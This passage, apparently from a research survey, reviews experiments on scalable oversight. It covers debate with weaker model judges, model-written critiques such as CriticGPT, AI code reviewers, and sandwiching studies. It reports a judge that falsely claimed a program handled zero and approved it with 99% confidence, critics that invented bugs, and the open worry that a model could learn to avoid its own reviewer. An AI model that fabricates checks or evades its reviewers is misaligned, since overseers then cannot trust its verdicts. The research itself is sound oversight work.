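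A later version of GPT-4o, trained on the same questions and answering without debate, scored 79.8%. GPT-4o mini with debates therefore did about as well as the stronger model alone, while GPT-3.5 did worse.

The result depended on how the judge was trained. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind one, whichever model was debating. Judges trained on debaters of mixed skill, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, did not benefit either, and the experimenters presume that these judges learned to ignore the debates. The experimenters also found that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. A commenter objected that a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates might do worse with weaker debaters because their debates looked unfamiliar. The experimenters replied that an untrained judge gave the debaters roughly the same ratings. This supports the ranking of the debaters but does not rule out unfamiliarity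 as an explanation for the accuracy trend.

### A critic that may agree or disagree

Elasky and colleagues changed the format and used much newer models. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees, and both then give two rounds of speeches. The weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither format forces a model to defend an answer it considers wrong, a requirement that made consultancy easy to beat in earlier studies.

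The problems came from two datasets with reliable answer keys. The team used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 contains 120 evaluation puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid for a new case.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure because a judge that approves nearly everything can have high accuracy when most answers are right. Take the answers that really are correct. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are true, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge labels "correct". The F1 score combines them:

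F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same calculation for incorrect answers gives a second F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of answers are right and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

Debate clearly raised macro-F1 for three of the five pairs of models and had no detectable effect for the other two. The table lists the stronger model first in each pair. The accuracies are calculated from the error counts in the paper.

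| Pair and task | Accepting every answer | Judge sees answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own verdict | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 63% | 76% | 81% | 92% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 61% | 63% | 70% | 81% | 78% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 74% | 78% | 80% | 88% | 89% | 14.0 points |
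| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 68% | 83% | 82% | 83% | 80% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 76% | −0.2 points |

For the first three pairs, debate passed tests that the 2024 experiments had failed. Judges who saw a debate were 10 to 18 points more accurate than when they saw only the answer, and 14 to 29 points more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The gains are imprecise on the puzzles, where the 95% intervals for the gain in macro-F1 run from about 6 points to 23 or 26. For the last two pairs, the study could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

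However, the judge would have done about as well by copying the critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's accuracy with debate was within three points of the critic's own. Debate raised the weaker judge to the level of the stronger critic, but because the judge added little of its own, this is enough only if the critic is honest.

### What kind of errors the critic prevented

Judges approved fewer wrong answers under debate than under consultancy, but rejected right answers about as often. Elasky and colleagues report that approvals of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges approved, fell from roughly 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Opus.

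The results vary more when the comparison is with a judge that sees only the answer. The critic's opening statement cut approvals of wrong answers by 35 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair and 20.5 for Gemini. Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem when judging alone, rejecting many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve. The critic increased its approval of right answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5, which made it more accurate but slightly lowered its catch rate.

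On the puzzles, a proposer's defense without a critic helped judges recognize correct solutions but also led them to accept more wrong ones. On the code problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution did not replace the benefit of a critic. It made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

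Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarize them.

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had almost no lead over its judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points of macro-F1 better. Every stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose judges gained nothing, so that difference does not explain why only some pairs succeeded.

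To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the team had Claude Opus review transcripts and record when a judge did its own work, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. When a critic was present, the three successful judges did so in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person has checked Claude Opus's labels, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a change this large.

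Two transcripts show the difference. One problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program ruled out totals that were too small but used the wrong minimum. When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic argued that the true minimum was higher, the judge worked out the minimum itself, built a new test with three nodes, and found the error.

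In the other transcript, the gpt-oss critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero and printed the right answer, but no such rule existed. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

### Stronger judges and simpler instructions

Elasky and colleagues tested the first condition more directly by replacing the judge in the larger Qwen pair. They gave the same solutions and speeches to Qwen3.5-122B, the model used for the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 under debate. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors on its own.

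The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defense and construct their own checks, which sometimes led the 35B judge to invent bugs. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically clear. The team did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains there may also depend partly on the prompt.

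These results suggest that a larger gap between critic and judge can make debate more valuable, as long as the judge is capable enough to use the help. Gemma 7B in the 2024 study and Qwen3-4B in this one did not benefit from stronger debaters.

### One critique did as well as a longer debate

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues found that judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether or not they also read the later speeches. For the larger Qwen pair, ending the debate after the opening statement cut the cost per problem by about two thirds. The 2024 experiments also found no significant benefit from extra rounds.

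This makes the result better evidence for independent criticism than for debate, which in theory relies on rebuttals. The later speeches might still be useful in training, but the study did not test this.

### Mathematics results and the judge's dependence on the critic

In June 2026, the team added 721 to 745 olympiad-level mathematics problems per pair, taken from three collections, and reported macro-F1 for each format.

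| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and opening critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The team counts the first two pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy, which brings the total to five successes out of eight. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw only the answer. For gpt-oss, debate only reversed that decline. Debate improved on the unaided judge only for the larger Qwen pair.

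Mathematics is also a less reliable test than the other two tasks. Elasky and colleagues left it out of their original study because a final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted a crucial step without checking it, yet the solution counted as correct under the answer key.

The team then found that, across three pairs, the judge's recall was 78% to 90% when the critic was right and 47% to 56% when it was wrong. Some of the drop must come from difficulty, since critics tend to fail on harder problems. Even so, the team concluded that judges probably often accepted the critic's verdict without following instructions to check the solution themselves. This weakens the second proposed condition. The high rates of checking came only from correct verdicts, so they cannot show how well a judge resists a mistaken critic.

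### Objections to the measure and the format

In an online discussion of the work, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favor debate even if the judge had learned nothing. If half of the answers are right and the judge guesses at random, its macro-F1 is 0.50 when it approves half of them but about 0.40 when it approves 90%. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so it could score lower for that reason alone.

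In reply, the team calculated that random judges approving answers as often as the real ones would have differed by only about one point of macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pair on code, compared with the 14 points observed. The team also reported balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50% however often the judge approves. On code, debate still beat consultancy by 14.0 points for Gemini, 13.1 for Opus and 14.3 for the larger Qwen pair, with no clear difference for the other two pairs. In mathematics, the gains were 6.3 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.8 for gpt-oss, and the smaller Qwen pair again showed no clear gain. Ordinary accuracy rose less, by 8 to 11 points in the original three successes, so the gain appears on all three measures, though its size varies.

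The same researcher argued that letting the critic agree makes the format closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to an adversarial debate. The team accepted that its format was collaborative. It had told the proposer and critic in their prompts that both could win if the solution was correct and the critic said so. This is a sensible way to get accurate labels from models that are trying to help. The experiments don't show what would happen if the critic wanted the judge to approve a wrong answer, and the drop in recall when critics are merely mistaken is not encouraging.

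### What so few pairs can establish

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with five pairs, they cannot separate the effect of the critic's lead over the judge from that of general capability. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and the other two met neither of the proposed conditions. Adding mathematics raised the count to eight, but with the same models. The Gemini and Opus pairs were tested only on puzzles and the others only on code and mathematics, so the effects of task and model are also hard to separate.

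All the pairs also came from a single model family. A judge may follow a critic from its own family more easily but may share the critic's blind spots. Giving one judge critics of several strengths and families would test the explanation more directly.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of models. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate raised judges' false positive rate from 30%, when they saw only the answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which can make a judge look wrong for approving a valid program. An automated review flagged 57% of the 1,140 tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the team found it only after an unfavorable result, and then used other datasets for its main study.

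Every judge in these experiments was a language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* varied only the judge. The contrast in its title suggests that results from weak model judges may understate how much debate can help people.

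## Model-written critiques of code and of a model's own answers

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided most of the benefit of debate, but all their judges were language models. Several other experiments have given people a critique on its own.

A model can also criticize and rewrite its own draft with no evaluator involved. Any improvement in the answer is therefore not evidence that critiques make evaluators more accurate.

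### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries and tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, in at most a paragraph. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 of these questions, with answers, on about 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. One summary gave the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

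The labelers first wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them. They then wrote critiques and improved versions of that model's summaries, and finally judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The final models learned all the tasks together by imitating the labelers, with no reinforcement learning. Each could write a summary, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, describe a flaw, estimate whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary. Because the same model wrote and critiqued summaries, its critiques could draw on everything it had learned.

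In the main experiment, labelers listed every fault they could find in a summary of a passage about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the team's best model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt and edit them. Each question had three summaries. The best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one in good faith and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice.

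Assisted labelers listed about 50% more faults in roughly the same time, and edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6. Most of the additional faults were minor, though labelers also found more serious ones.

A labeler who accepted bogus critiques would also list more faults, so lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The deliberately flawed summaries allowed a check on accuracy because their writers had recorded the flaw in each one. Assisted labelers found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error.

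The people who wrote the flawed summaries also judged whether the other critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of those from assisted labelers and 73% of those from unassisted ones. With assistance, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

This is good evidence that critiques raised the catch rate, although assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. It does not show how often critiques led people to mark down a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues also note that the task was not very hard for people, who needed at most about ten minutes, and that there was no objective standard for a good summary.

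### Better critics and subtler mistakes

Saunders and colleagues had each of five increasingly capable models critique its own summaries. Labelers rated the larger models' critiques as helpful more often, both across all summaries and across only those in which labelers had found a fault themselves.

The larger models' summaries were also harder to criticize. Labelers found no faults in less than 15% of the worst models' summaries, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. Even when a summary had a known fault, critics wrote helpful critiques less often if a larger model had written it. But as model size increased, the critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticize, so size helped overall.

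In this comparison, the adviser and the model under evaluation improved together, which is the case that matters most for a growing capability gap. But the labelers rated critiques, and the experiment that measured whether people found more flaws used critiques from the best model only. Neither experiment can show that people's accuracy rises with the size of the critic.

The 30% figure also depends on labelers noticing faults, and they overlooked many. In the assistance experiment, labelers found no faults in 46% of the best model's summaries when they worked alone and in 22% when they had help. Some of the larger models' summaries that seemed faultless probably had faults that labelers missed.

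Saunders and colleagues repeated the comparison on four tasks that a program could grade: adding six-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles, putting words in alphabetical order and answering reading questions. The trends were generally similar but less consistent. They saw no strong reason to think critics will always improve faster than the outputs they criticize, and did not know whether the trend would hold if both the author and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

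### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A model might recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain why, and a person who relies on its critiques would then approve the answer. To look for such cases, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, using two drafts of each answer:

- **Generating (G):** the average quality of a single draft.
- **Discriminating (D):** the quality of the draft that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
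- **Critiquing (C):** the quality of the draft that comes out better when the model criticizes both and a person judges which critiques are valid and how serious the faults are.

One measure of quality is how often the selected draft beats a single draft from the same model. For G this rate is 50% by definition. A perfect selector would reach 75%, because half the time it would keep the draft it is compared with, a tie that counts as half a win, and the other half it would replace that draft with a better one.

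The difference between D and G indicates how well the model can tell which of its own answers are worse, and the difference between C and G indicates how much a person can learn from its critiques. If D exceeds C, the model's yes-or-no estimates separate good drafts from bad ones better than its written critiques do. For example, if selection by the model's estimates wins 62% of the time and selection by its critiques wins 57%, the five-point gap reflects information that the model has but does not convey in its critiques.

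The models were better at judging whether an answer was flawed (D) than at pointing out the flaws in a critique (C) for the summaries and the logic puzzles. The reverse was true for addition and the reading questions. In summarization, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they apparently still left out about as many of the flaws they could detect as smaller models did.

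That reading assumes that a model which gives a high probability of a flaw has detected a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that the model could instead recognize a labeler's writing style and predict a flaw because that labeler tends to make mistakes. The measure also favors critiquing in one respect, since a model can guess at faults and leave the person to discard the bad guesses.

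McAleese and colleagues tried to measure the same gap on code by training classifiers to predict whether it contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can therefore uncover problems that a yes-or-no estimate misses, so D is not an upper limit on what a critic could find. McAleese and colleagues concluded that classifiers were not a good enough way to extract what a model knows, and they left the question open.

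### CriticGPT and paid code reviewers

McAleese and colleagues ran their main experiments on real programming requests to ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that they trained with RLHF to comment on Python code.

ChatGPT's unaltered answers made poor training data because many contained no serious bug and raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the answers and describe each bug as if they had found it during a code review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The team trained the critic's reward model on these rankings.

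The team tested the critics on two sets of programs, one with bugs that contractors had inserted and one with bugs that ChatGPT had made and a rater had already noticed. The natural bugs were less severe and easier to find, as one would expect given that selection.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the reviewers wrote less, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. The paper adds that some people could surely outperform the models.

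In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The results below are for the natural bugs.

| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Preferred to a review by a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT | Higher | Most | 63% |
| Person starting from CriticGPT's comments | Higher | In between | 60% |

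People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone, but not more complete ones than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false or trivial complaints.

Every program in both sets had a known bug. The experiment therefore shows that critics help people find bugs in faulty code, but it cannot show how often critiques would lead a reviewer to reject working code.

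### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to report one that does not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. In one example, CriticGPT commented on two short, human-written encryption functions and invented at least one of its objections.

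The team used a sampling method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control this trade-off without retraining the critic. The method makes the model begin a comment by quoting a piece of the code, and then draws four possible continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the model start another comment on each, and continues for four rounds. This produces 4 + 3 × 2 × 4 = 28 candidate critiques. The method then selects the one with the highest value of

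reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the method selects the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and it selects the longer one. CriticGPT made an average of two to five comments across the four bonuses the team tried. Higher bonuses produced critiques that were more complete but contained more false claims.

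For a given rate of false or trivial claims, people working with CriticGPT covered more of the serious problems in their reviews than the models alone did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best training data, because an RLHF run at each one would have cost too much.

The right setting depends partly on how well people recognize invented faults, and they may miss many. In a related test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They noticed 44% of the errors that the experimenters had planted and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. If human reviewers are no better at recognizing false bug reports, a critic that makes many claims could lower their accuracy on working code.

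### Direct tests of people's accuracy

McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed that people who find more problems also give more accurate ratings. In an appendix, they describe an attempt to test this assumption with difficult programming competition tasks, for which automatic tests show whether a program is correct. They gave contractors one program that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked them to choose the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. Some contractors also saw a critique of each program.

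The critiques did not significantly help. Finding pairs that were hard enough for people had taken the model many attempts at each problem, but the critic had only one attempt at each program and usually could not find the bugs. The critic was also an early version without the search method. Still, this was the only experiment in the paper that measured whether evaluators reached the right verdict, so it tests evaluator accuracy better than the larger positive result on bug-finding does.

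In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers. They planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs. The faults ranged from confusing structure and wrong documentation to logical errors. Developers reviewed some programs from scratch, some with a GPT-4 review as a starting point, and some with a review that correctly listed every planted fault. The team analyzed 24 reviews from each condition.

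Developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults whether they worked from scratch or started from GPT-4's review. Starting from the review did not save them time or make them more confident. It led them to report more problems overall, but two independent developers rated GPT-4's additional suggestions as less serious than the planted faults.

GPT-4's reviews had already named 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found 50%. If developers given a GPT-4 review had searched as carefully as those working alone, and their findings had been independent of GPT-4's, the combination would have caught about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). Some overlap is likely, so the realistic figure is lower, though it should still exceed 50%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to attention, since developers who began with a model's review mostly examined the lines it had flagged.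 Across the 24 reviews, these developers commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who started from scratch.

The experiment is small. Its regression estimate is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from half to double the odds of finding a fault. If the baseline chance is 50%, that is a range of about 33% to 67%.

When the starting review named every planted fault, developers usually reported all of them. None of the review's comments were false, so this does not show that the developers checked them well. Together with the CriticGPT results, this finding suggests that a reviewer who starts from a model's critique finds about as many faults as the model does. CriticGPT was far better than the contractors at finding bugs, so it raised their coverage. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4 was no better than professional developers, and its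 reviews made no difference.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the model's review only after they have finished their own, which might change this. That would make sense if people and models notice different things, and some evidence suggests they do. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 179 proposed code changes and found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments. About 40% of the additional problems it reported were meaningful.

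### Code reviewers in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a short program, the Codex reviewer can read the whole code base and run code. Both abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) per day.

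Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, that catching the bug saves an hour, and that a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If fixing the problem saves only 10 minutes, the required chance rises to 75%. The best trade-off between catching problems and avoiding false alarms is therefore different for serious bugs and matters of style. It is also different in training, where Trębacz and colleagues want an automatic checker to find as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms.

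At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions from other AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

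OpenAI counted any code change that addressed a comment, while Zhong and colleagues counted specific suggestions from a range of tools. OpenAI was also reporting on its own product. Neither figure measures accuracy, because developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, and nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that merged changes have needed fewer bug fixes, which would be more direct evidence, but they give no numbers. They also warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

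### How often recent reviewers approve wrong code

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires code that someone else has reliably labeled right or wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) gave models 492 short pieces of AI-written code with the problem descriptions. GPT-4o classified 68.5% of them correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%.

Much newer models still approve many wrong programs when the errors are hard to find. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. After stricter tests and a manual check, the team counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests. An effort setting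 controlled how much work they did before giving a verdict.

| Reviewer | False positive rate at low effort | False positive rate at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, and the difference was statistically clear for Opus and Haiku. Effort also mattered more than the choice of model. At high effort, the false positive rates of the smallest and largest models were only six percentage points apart. But even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes.

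The reviewers rarely rejected correct code. Across all three models and three effort levels (the third was medium), they rejected 27 of 315 correct submissions, or 9%, and 205 of 495 wrong ones, or 41%. Shen and colleagues count about 17% of the agents' Django changes that pass the usual tests as wrong under the stricter ones. At that rate, the reviewers' accuracy would be

0.833 × 0.914 + 0.167 × 0.414 ≈ 0.83,

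which is about the same as the deference baseline of 83% from approving everything. The reviews would still be of some use, since the share of approved changes that are correct would rise from 83% to about 89%.

These figures may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original issue may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer who approved them was arguably right. Without those 32, the study no longer finds a clear benefit from more effort. Opus had also apparently seen some of the official fixes in training, and it was more likely to approve a wrong change when it recalled the fix.

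Reviewers can also raise too many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements without running tests, and examines how prompts that ask for explanations and fixes contribute to this. Shen and colleagues told their reviewer to reject code only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters, which may explain why it raised so few false alarms and missed so many problems.

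Results on planted errors are more favorable. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in total in ten psychology papers and tested several frontier models and two commercial review tools on them (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Using several critics finds more errors, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

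In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed reviews of articles in Nature-family journals. One noted that GPT-5.2 was the only reviewer to question a contradiction about a device's protective coating. Cases like this show that a model can find real problems that people overlook, but they don't show how often it does.

### Models that revise and review their own work

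Saunders and colleagues also had models improve their own summaries, either by rewriting them directly or by writing a critique first and then revising in response to it. Both methods improved the larger models' summaries but had little or no effect on those of the smaller models.

Revising from a critique gave better results than direct rewriting only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it considered most helpful. This takes extra computation, and using that computation to produce eight direct rewrites and keep the best one may have worked even better. A model can therefore improve its answers without writing a critique that anyone could read, and the improvement does not help a person judge whether the final answer is right.

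McAleese and colleagues note that in earlier research, models corrected themselves more reliably when they received new information, such as the result of running a program, than when they only reconsidered their answers. A revision can also break something that worked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which compares models that review each other's programs, therefore counts new errors separately from fixes.

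Self-critique matters for oversight when people use it to decide whether to accept an output. This happens with Codex, where the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that checking a change takes far less computation than writing it. Even with a small fraction of the writer's computation, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that developers had already confirmed.

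The advantage was smaller on the model's own work. The reviewer consistently found fewer of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less computation. The reviewer might miss the same kinds of errors that Codex missed when writing the code, or Codex's errors might be subtler. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also included only problems that people or an earlier reviewer had already found, so it omits errors that both the model and its users overlook.

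In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues regard these rates as similar and conclude that the reviewer is still effective on its own model's code. But if the reviewer missed its own model's errors, it would make fewer comments, and developers could still act on just as large a share of them. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether a model is learning to avoid its own checks.

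## Human raters given AI advice on facts and safety

The critique experiments mostly measured how many faults people found. Other researchers have given people an AI's answer, or its help in working out their own, and measured whether they reached the right verdict. The catch rate in these experiments is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which people still answered correctly. On questions with more than two options, it can understate how often people rejected the AI's answer, because someone can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

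### People and a chat model did better together than apart

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study the oversight of superhuman systems before they exist. Experimenters choose a task on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to get the most reliable answers they can, and the experts check the results only at the end. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

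Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version at Anthropic, with existing answer keys in place of the experts, and reported it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, and another five answered 100 questions about QuALITY stories. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. The assistant had the whole story in its context, while the people in the QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read it in full. Both groups later answered 100 different questions without the assistant.

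| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the unaided baseline by 18 and 28 points. They also beat the deference baseline, even when the researchers had the model reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that a reward model scored highest.

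These averages imply only a minimum catch rate. If the model is right 65.6% of the time, people must correct at least about 28% of its wrong answers to reach 75.4%, even if they never reject a right answer. For the stories, the minimum is about 30%. These estimates are rough because the model and the people answered different samples of questions.

Participants described how they had questioned the model. On the exam questions, they trusted its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer. They also asked separately whether each option was true or false, clearing the model's memory in between to expose contradictions. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then checked whether it appeared in the text.

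The results still fall well short of the expert estimates, and AI help made people overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the highest level of confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81% of those.

Two design choices may have favored the method. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five for scoring so well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). That kept the participants less able than the model, as sandwiching requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. Such feedback wouldn't be available to people overseeing a model on questions without known answers, but it seems to have mattered little here, since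 accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

People's prior knowledge may explain more of the gain on exam questions than how well they questioned the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations that Bowman and colleagues collected. On MMLU, people who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. People were most accurate when they had not consulted the model. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

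Recchia and colleagues take this as a sign of the strategy mentioned earlier, answering what one knows and deferring on the rest. Suppose that a person knows a share *k* of the answers and that the model is right with probability *p*, whether or not the person knows the answer. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*

advantage over always deferring = *k* × (1 − *p*).

This simple account fits the exam results well. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 57%, the unaided score in the experiment. If they instead copied the model's answers on the questions they did not know, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. People with the model scored 75.4%.

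The close match does not prove that people used this strategy. People and models tend to know many of the same things, and any overlap would lower the predicted score, so careful questioning could explain part of the gain. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also only a correlation. People probably asked more about hard questions, which they would have got wrong more often even if asking helped.

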